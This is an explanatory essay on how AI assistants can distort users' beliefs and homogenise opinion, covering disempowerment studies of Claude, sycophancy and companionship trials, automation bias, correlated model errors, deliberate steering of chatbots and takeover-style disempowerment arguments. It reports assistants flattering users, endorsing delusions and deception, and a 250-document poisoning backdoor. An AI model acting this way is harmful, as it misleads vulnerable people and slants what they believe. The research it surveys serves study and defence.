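The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which takes three forms:

| Form | What happens in the conversation | Example |
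|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant supports or supplies a false or unprovable belief | It agrees that a technical glitch proves someone is spying on the user |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves a moral verdict to the assistant | It calls a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave |
| Action distortion | The user hands over a choice or message that should express their own values | It writes romantic messages, which the user sends unchanged |

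Taking advice isn't disempowering in itself, since a patient who defers to a good doctor may be doing what she wants. Sharma and colleagues also looked for four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, needing it to get through the day, and vulnerability, such as a personal crisis. Disempowerment potential generally rose with the severity of each factor. This correlation doesn't show that attachment, for example, causes the harm, because people in a crisis may both grow attached to an assistant and ask it riskier questions.

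One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Of the three forms, reality distortion potential was most often rated severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability.

To show what such a small rate could mean, the researchers imagined a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day:

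100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000

If Claude's rate held for a much larger service with different users and a different model, about 76,000 conversations a day would have severe reality distortion potential. One person can have several such conversations, and the "severe" category includes fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions, so this figure isn't a count of deluded people.

Sorting errors can also distort estimates of rare events. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% is 1,140. If the software wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would add about 750 false cases. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one step of the human's, but rating a "moderate" conversation as "severe" would still count as close enough. The first filter lowered the count by discarding about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.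 The 76,000 figure is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all conversations. The overall average is therefore much lower than the rate for someone who uses an assistant mainly for personal advice.

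In a few conversations, users seem to have been harmed. Some sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". Others ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators over beliefs that Claude had endorsed. The researchers found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They consider these lower bounds, since people who regret a message may never return to say so. But a transcript can't show what the person would have done without Claude. Someone who already suspected their neighbours, for example, might have confronted them anyway.

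In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when the transcript showed signs of a misaligned action, which users often regretted. People can't object to a distortion they haven't noticed, so their approval is a poor safeguard against it.

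These ratings could mislead a developer who trains on them, for the same reasons that apply to flattery in general. However, when Sharma and colleagues tested a standard preference model on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how often they were disempowering. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and users never saw an alternative, so they might have liked a more balanced answer just as much.

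### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments, which can separate the effect of flattering advice from the kind of person who seeks it. The 1,604 participants received either sycophantic or non-sycophantic advice about a conflict with another person. In one experiment, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

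Participants who got the sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the sycophancy must have caused these differences.

A likely explanation is that the sycophantic model kept attention on the user. Its replies were less likely to mention the other person or their perspective. Cheng and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it suggests this mechanism but doesn't confirm it. The experiments also measured intentions rather than later behaviour. Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad, since some people in a conflict have done nothing wrong.

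Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants were slightly less keen to reuse an extra-sycophantic chatbot, which seems to contradict the finding that flattery brings people back. The topic of conversation may explain the difference, since someone who has just argued with a friend may want support, while someone deciding how to invest has more to lose from hearing only one side.

People act on personal advice from AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI...* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk with a chatbot for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, 75% later reported following its advice. After two to three weeks, their well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about their hobbies, but apparently no worse either, so willingness to follow advice is not by itself evidence of harm.

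### Companionship and loneliness

Estimates of how many young people use AI for company vary widely. A Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (reported in Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK had interacted with an AI companion.

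Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, got a much lower figure from younger people. It surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and about eight in ten of those online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Only 9% of these users, or roughly 7% of children online, had wanted company or someone to talk to, compared with 53% who had used it for schoolwork, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). The surveys differed in their questions as well as their age groups, and fewer people will say they use a chatbot for company than will say they have ever tried an AI companion.

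Ofcom's discussion paper *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) considers risks that go beyond individual harmful messages. Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. Every reply may be acceptable, yet the child could come to rely on the chatbot instead of talking to the friends. A safety test that checks one reply at a time would miss this. Researchers don't yet know how often this happens, and Ofcom's survey measured use but did not measure harm.

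In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. Moving to a new town, for example, could make someone both lonelier and more likely to try an AI companion. Most respondents weren't isolated, since about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. In most countries, young people were more likely to rate their AI companionship medium than high or low.

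Randomised trials of AI companions give better evidence of cause, and some have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that chatting with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as chatting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. They also had people talk to a companion daily for a week. Loneliness fell after each session and was lower than in a control group on most days.

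That week-long study may overstate the benefit for two reasons. Loneliness also fell in the control group, so some of the improvement was not due to the chatbot. The researchers analysed only people who completed all seven days, and those who found the chats unhelpful may have been more likely to drop out. The study shows relief over hours and days, which is worth having, but it doesn't show that people stay less lonely.

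A longer trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games. People who most wanted social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends. These last findings are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to see the chatbot as humanlike.

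Cathy Fang and colleagues ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to help with loneliness and dependence at first, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

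The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Although the trial was randomised, this doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to chat and lonelier people may have chatted more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people lonelier. To test the effect of heavier use, researchers would have to randomly assign different amounts of use and make sure that people kept to them.

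None of these trials rules out serious effects on a few people. If some users benefit while others are harmed, the average can hide the harm, and a trial of a few hundred people is unlikely to detect a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

The rarest and most alarming reports concern people whose delusions begin or worsen while they are talking to a chatbot. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", although it isn't a recognised diagnosis. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, lists "delusional spirals", emotional dependence and suicide among the harms that journalists and researchers have begun to report, especially after long use.

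Sharma and colleagues found one group of conversations in which Claude told users that ordinary events, such as a workplace encounter or a coincidence of timing, proved that relatives or intelligence services were targeting them. In another group, it agreed with users that they were prophets or divine beings. Its language was emphatic ("CONFIRMED"), and it rarely or never suggested that they speak to a professional.

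In the wider set of conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, the usual mechanism was the assistant agreeing with the user, and outright invention was uncommon. Most of these conversations escalated as the user raised a suspicion, the assistant endorsed it, and the user returned with a bigger claim built on the endorsement. The user in effect treats the assistant's agreement as a second opinion, although the assistant is mostly repeating what it has just heard.

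OpenAI has also tried to count such users. In October 2025, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them would have been well without ChatGPT.

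A service with 1.2 billion users will have many who become psychotic for reasons unrelated to it. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma et al., 2019) pooled studies from before modern chatbots and found about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, there would be about 320,000 new cases a year among the service's users even if chatbots had no effect. Individual reports can't establish whether the true number is higher.

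A chatbot could start a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen one that had already begun, or merely supply its theme, as radio and television did for earlier patients. The transcripts make the second possibility quite plausible, but they contain little about users' earlier health. Timing is also hard to interpret, because chatting until dawn causes sleep loss, which can trigger mania, but mania also makes people sleep less and talk more. A stronger study would follow heavy users and similar people who rarely use chatbots, and record when symptoms and heavy use began.

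Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories. But their participants had described themselves as unsure, and people with delusions typically aren't, so it would be unwise to assume that a chatbot can treat psychosis with a good argument. Developers can still train an assistant not to agree when a user says strangers are following them, without waiting for proof that such replies cause illness.

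### When professionals defer to a decision aid

Trained people can also rely too heavily on AI. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's recommendation more weight than it deserves. It can lead a doctor to follow a wrong recommendation, or to miss something because the system didn't flag it.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for signs of cancer, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of these were deliberately wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

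| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The radiologists knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than usual. A human reviewer is a weaker safeguard than "a doctor always decides" implies.

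Reliance could also affect how well people work without the system. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied this at four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the live video, but doctors still did some procedures without it.

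The researchers compared only the unaided procedures. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it. Three months seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill, so a lapse in attention is more plausible. But the clinics also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The clinics also didn't decide at random which patients had the software. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything.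 The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't settle whether using the software caused the fall.

The software helps doctors while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi et al., 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials, in which doctors found adenomas in about 45% of patients with AI and 37% without it. Many of the extra growths were small, so the benefit for cancer prevention is less certain. A clinic could accept some loss of unaided skill in return for better detection if the software is nearly always available. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that people who use GPS have lost little that matters by forgetting how to steer by the stars. But doctors, unlike most drivers, also need the skill to notice when the software is wrong.

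### The Minab school strike

Maven, a US military system built by Palantir, combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps staff choose targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,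 said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. If an old record listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed it as designed, and staff could still have trusted the result too much. Amodei's statement that a human decides also fits, since automation bias is a mistake that human makes.

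The speed of the campaign suggests, but doesn't prove, that staff skipped their checks. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But if each check takes ten minutes, a thousand take about 167 hours, which seven people working around the clock could do in a day. Staff may also have checked many targets before the war began.

Outdated information can cause such a disaster without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, and the United States blamed old maps and faulty databases. To establish that over-reliance on Maven contributed to the disaster in Minab, investigators would need to know what the system displayed about the school, how long anyone spent checking that information, and what happened to the warnings. They would also need to know how often staff rejected Maven's other suggestions, because reviewers who reject almost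 none may not be checking them carefully.

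## What changes when a few companies' models inform millions of people?

A doctor who trusts a wrong suggestion from a decision aid may harm one patient. If a thousand hospitals use the same software, all of them may get the same wrong suggestion. This is a correlated error, a mistake or slant that appears in many places at once because they share a model. It can happen without anyone intending it, but a population that relies on a handful of models is also easier to influence on purpose, because there are fewer systems to change.

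### Why extra advisers may add little

People often guard against a bad adviser by asking several. Suppose a buyer asks N valuers what a house is worth and takes the average. Let σ² be the variance of one valuer's error (the average of its square), and ρ the correlation between any two valuers' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same one. The sum of the errors has a variance of Nσ² from the individual valuers plus N(N − 1)ρσ² from the pairs, as *Hear Both Sides* (2026) shows in an appendix. Dividing by N² gives

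variance of the average error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Adding valuers shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If each valuer is typically wrong by £10,000, the average is typically wrong by these amounts:

| Number of valuers | Variance if ρ = 0 | Typical error | Variance if ρ = 0.3 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | £10,000 | σ² | £10,000 |
| 10 | 0.1σ² | £3,200 | 0.37σ² | £6,100 |
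| 100 | 0.01σ² | £1,000 | 0.307σ² | £5,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | £300 | 0.3007σ² | £5,500 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from ten valuers to a thousand improves the average by only about £600. In general, N valuers with correlation ρ are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies this formula to panels of AI judges and notes that the figure levels off at 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.3 even a million valuers are worth only 3.3 independent ones.

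The formula leaves out any bias that is the same in every case. If every valuer overvalues every house by £5,000, the average is also £5,000 too high. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that, with a shared bias like this, a larger panel becomes more confident but stays almost as biased as one member.

Accuracy matters as well as independence. A single model with an error variance of 0.2σ² would be more accurate than the average of any number of those correlated valuers. Replacing many mediocre advisers with one good one can improve most decisions while making the worst case worse. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 1% chance of misjudging a new drug. If their errors are independent, about ten will misjudge it, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If they all follow one model that has the same 1% chance of error, usually none will misjudge it, but there is a 1%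 chance that all 1,000 will, in which case no colleague is likely to notice the mistake.

### How alike different models are

Using several models would solve much of this problem if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this overlap may be harmless. A tempting wrong option attracts people too, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on an answer the test marks as wrong.

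Taking a majority vote among several models doesn't improve accuracy much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, compared with 5.8 for human annotators. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

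*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result in law. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer. If three chatbots give someone the same answer to a legal question, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than it seems.

Shared errors can also exclude people. Kim's team simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the harm. But an applicant whom the models undervalue would gain little by applying elsewhere.

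The evidence is weaker for requests with no right answer, such as slogans and stories. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They used software to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were. Replies from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most replies said that time is a river, and a smaller group were about weaving. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to such similar text could make people's thinking more uniform.

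Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the overlap is real but smaller than it looks. Replies to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express clearly different ideas, because they share a topic and a style. The original study also had no human comparison, and people too have compared time to a river, at least since Heraclitus. When Schaeffer's team asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the replies became more varied by the similarity measures, but the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. A company could easily add such an instruction for every user.

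There is some direct evidence that AI models affect what people write. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers judged short stories more creative when the writers had received ideas from an AI model, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety appeared only across the whole group.

The similarity between companies' models does not extend to politics. In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by a Cornell professor, asked two models whom to vote for in US elections and told them not to hedge. OpenAI's model chose Democrats 97% of the time and Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, chose Republicans 92% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 林 explains in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026) that these percentages exclude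 refusals, which made up 313 of the OpenAI model's 1,437 replies and 375 of Grok's. Convovo tested the versions that software developers build into their own products, but the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question.

These two models differed sharply from each other, but each was consistent across 479 races with different candidates. A voter who used one of them to fill in a whole ballot would get the same slant in almost every race.

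### Feedback between users and models

Opinions could also become more alike, because developers train new models partly on what people say to the old ones. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false beliefs. Suppose many gardeners tell an assistant that coffee grounds keep slugs away. The developer trains the next version on their conversations, and it repeats the claim. The gardeners take this as independent confirmation, although the claim came from them, and they state it more confidently in the conversations used to train the version after that.

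In the mathematical version, each person repeatedly measures some quantity, with random error, and tells an AI system their current belief. The system combines everyone's beliefs and sends back the result. Let λ₁ be the weight the system gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the system's, where 1 means that they trust it as much as their own. With N participants, of whom one is the AI system, the group settles on a false value if

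(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

For 100 people and one system, weights of 0.11 are enough to cross the threshold, since 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. Below the threshold, people's own measurements gradually outweigh the echo and everyone reaches the truth.

The condition may not hold even with a hundred million users, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows. The result also requires that nobody corrects for the double counting. A developer could weaken the loop by giving less weight to opinions that users had probably taken from an earlier version of the model, if it could identify them.

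Qiu's team also simulated 100 people who consulted an AI authority about topics such as population decline. Their views converged, usually near one extreme. But the same small model played all 100 people and the authority, so its biases may have caused some of the convergence.

Evidence from real users is mixed. Researchers analysed about 840,000 conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models, and measured the variety of ideas in messages about morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over the period among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, although the measures gave conflicting results for one of them. When they followed heavy users individually, variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

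People may change what they type without changing what they believe. For example, someone who discovers that an assistant is good at tax forms may stop asking it about religion. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A chatbot company could test the idea properly by randomly assigning users to different versions and following them for months.

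The loop could run faster if AI systems did more of the research and writing themselves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and actively shapes the information around it. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent preparing a report on market sentiment finds a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems then spread the report, so a reader who later checks five articles would think there were five sources when there was only one.

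Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, also see benefits. An agent could argue the opposing side when a team agrees too easily, check facts on a large scale, or help record oral traditions that archives have neglected. To limit the risks, they propose that agents keep a record of where each claim came from and how the agents weighed conflicting evidence. Their paper offers forecasts and proposals rather than measurements, but such a record would directly address the problem of the five articles.

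### Who could steer people on purpose

So far, nobody has needed to intend the effect. A deliberate campaign can start from any of several positions, and these differ in the access required and in how an outsider might discover the campaign:

| Who | Access needed | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Control of the model's training, instructions or search tools | Published instructions, staff who speak out, repeated outside tests |
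| A government | Legal power over the developer, or a valuable contract to offer | Comparing models from different countries, or answers in different languages |
| An advertiser | Money, and a company willing to sell influence over answers | Comparing answers for people who see advertisements and people who don't |
| An outsider | A website or a large number of fake accounts | Tracing an answer to its sources, or platforms' records of how accounts behave |

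A model's owner can most easily steer what it tells people. Most assistants run with a system prompt, standing instructions that the company writes and users normally don't see. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for Grok's replies on X, and the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that an unauthorised modification had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in a statement quoted by IT-Online. The Decoder (2025) noted that the company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

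xAI promised to publish the system prompts, monitor Grok's answers around the clock and prevent staff from changing a prompt without review. The person who made the May change had got around the existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. If xAI's account is right, the incident isn't evidence that its owner ordered the change. But it does mean that a single edit could alter political answers for a large audience within hours.

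Two months later, Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Around the same time, the programmer Simon Willison saw from Grok's displayed searches that it sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects (Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025)). An owner's opinions can thus influence a model's answers even if nobody has written them into its instructions.

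These cases came to light quickly because they were clumsy. A small, consistent slant would be much harder to find, as Velez and colleagues' test of a secret campaign suggests. A published system prompt doesn't reveal what a company did in training, and it may not include everything the model receives. Convovo's researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some of their requests to Grok, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). This doesn't establish that the instructions caused Grok's preference for Republicans.

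Outside tests are more useful if researchers start them before anything goes wrong. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes a survey of more than 12,000 questions that researchers put to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. An auditor with such a record can compare a model's answers before and after an update without deciding what a perfectly neutral answer would be. The record can't show why the answers changed, so the company could still claim that a deliberate slant was accidental.

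A government can influence what models say by regulating the companies that provide them. China's 2023 rules for public AI services require their output to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot has refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Democratic governments can also apply pressure as customers. A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order covers only government purchases, but a developer might find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain two.

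Refusals are easy to spot, and a user can ask a foreign model the same question. When the developer has published the model's weights, others can also try to remove the restrictions. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained a DeepSeek model to answer questions that the original avoided. A government would be harder to catch if it asked a company to change a model's emphasis instead of making it refuse, particularly if the request was secret and the company didn't publish the model's weights.

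Advertisers have so far bought space beside chatbots' answers rather than influence over them. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them affect what ChatGPT says. Keeping them separate matters because people are bad at spotting a paid recommendation inside an answer. Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 179 people, using a chatbot that worked product advertisements into its replies. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred the replies that contained them.

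No published evidence shows that an advertiser has paid to change ChatGPT's answers. An auditor could look for this influence by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertisements, or before and after a company starts to advertise. A difference as small as the 52% to 48% preference between two insurers in the earlier example would take thousands of questions to detect. A company that depends on advertising could also design its assistant to keep people chatting. This test would miss that slower effect, and disclosure rules for advertising wouldn't cover it.

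### Outsiders who seed sources or run fake accounts

Someone with no influence over an AI company can still try to change the text its models use. Assistants that search the web depend on what they find there. Begeek reported that when Convovo switched off Grok's web search in a small test, Grok refused to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that campaign strategists were publishing more material in formats that suit chatbots, such as bullet points, hoping for more favourable answers. This is legal and not very different from writing a clear leaflet, but it benefits candidates who publish a lot.

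Propagandists can do the same with false claims. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, publishes millions of articles a year, most of which attract few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Later that year, researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a rate of about 5%. They suggested that chatbots repeated the claims mainly when little reliable information existed and a search found few pages besides the network's. If so, propaganda campaigns would work better on obscure topics than on well-reported ones, and publishing accurate information early would be a useful defence.

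Seeding a model's training data is slower, because the attacker must wait for a developer to collect the material, but it may not take many documents. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase. The number needed stayed about the same for models of very different sizes. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could change how a model generally portrays a politician, which is much harder than making it produce gibberish on cue.

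Outsiders can also reach people directly through fake accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes swarms of cooperating AI agents that imitate how people behave in groups. Older networks of fake accounts often posted identical text, which made them easy to find. Agents could give each account its own style and history, answer replies, and make a fringe opinion seem popular. They could also fill forums with material that other models later read.

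Schroeder and colleagues describe an emerging danger whose ultimate impact, they say, is "not predetermined". One small case suggests that detection would be difficult. Over about four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's moderators learned of it when the researchers told them. The researchers used only a handful of accounts, though, and a swarm would leave more traces, such as accounts created together or active at the same hours. Platforms hold those records, but outside researchers usually can't see them.

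### What limits the danger

Competition lets a user who dislikes Grok's politics switch to ChatGPT or an ordinary newspaper, and it gives rival companies an interest in publicising each other's failures. But it protects only people who compare sources, and one service may dominate even when several exist. Data from a user panel run by the marketing company Evertune suggest that ChatGPT received 70–85% of the prompts about the main US parties or the midterm elections (Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*). Companies could also compete by giving each group of voters an assistant that agrees with it, which would prevent a single national slant but make voters less likely to hear the other side.

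Personalisation already slants ChatGPT's election answers slightly towards the user's own party, according to preliminary results in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Just before the 2026 midterms, researchers had 160 American users ask the same election questions with the app's memory of earlier conversations turned on and then off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. Only 2 of 576 answers to voting questions contained an outright recommendation. Slants in opposite directions largely cancel out in a national total, so this result counts against the idea that one model pushes everyone the same way.

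Most people also have other sources. In surveys cited by the project, the share of US adults who had used AI for election information ranged from 8% to 40%, depending on the question. Friends, television and local newspapers don't share a chatbot's errors, though they might if the people behind them start using the same chatbot. By the formula above, one adviser with unrelated errors can be worth more than many more AI models. For a voter, reading a candidate's own website is probably a better check than asking a second assistant.

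Finally, models can correct errors as well as spread them. A widely used assistant could debunk conspiracy theories for anyone who asked, as the chatbot did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. A shared model's mistakes are also quicker to fix. If a thousand doctors each have a different wrong idea about a drug, somebody has to find and persuade every one of them, but once a developer learns of a model's mistake, the developer can correct it for all users in a day.

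## Could this influence add up to a catastrophe?

A mistake in a shared model can seriously harm many people, but the developer can usually correct it. Several researchers argue that AI's influence could add up to harm that nobody can correct. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish severe disasters from three permanent endpoints: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment means humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term future and any realistic way to regain it, although people may stay alive and even prosper. The risk of any of these three endpoints is called existential risk.

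Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that each step towards an endpoint needs its own evidence. For example, Sharma and colleagues found rare Claude conversations that could badly distort a user's view of reality, but this doesn't show that a whole society would lose touch with the truth, let alone permanently.

### Pursuing what is easy to measure

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign can learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and seeing which ones work. It can't learn by trial and error whether Alice would help to create the kind of society Bob wants. The argument runs as follows:

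1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and badly for other goals.
2. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, which widens this gap.
3. Companies, police forces and governments will increasingly use AI to pursue measurable proxies, such as profit or reported crime.
4. Under enough pressure, the proxies come apart from what people wanted. A police force can reduce complaints by suppressing them.
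5. Correcting the proxies eventually becomes too complex for people, so they leave that to AI systems which also pursue something measurable.

Conclusion: people lose any real ability to influence where society is heading.

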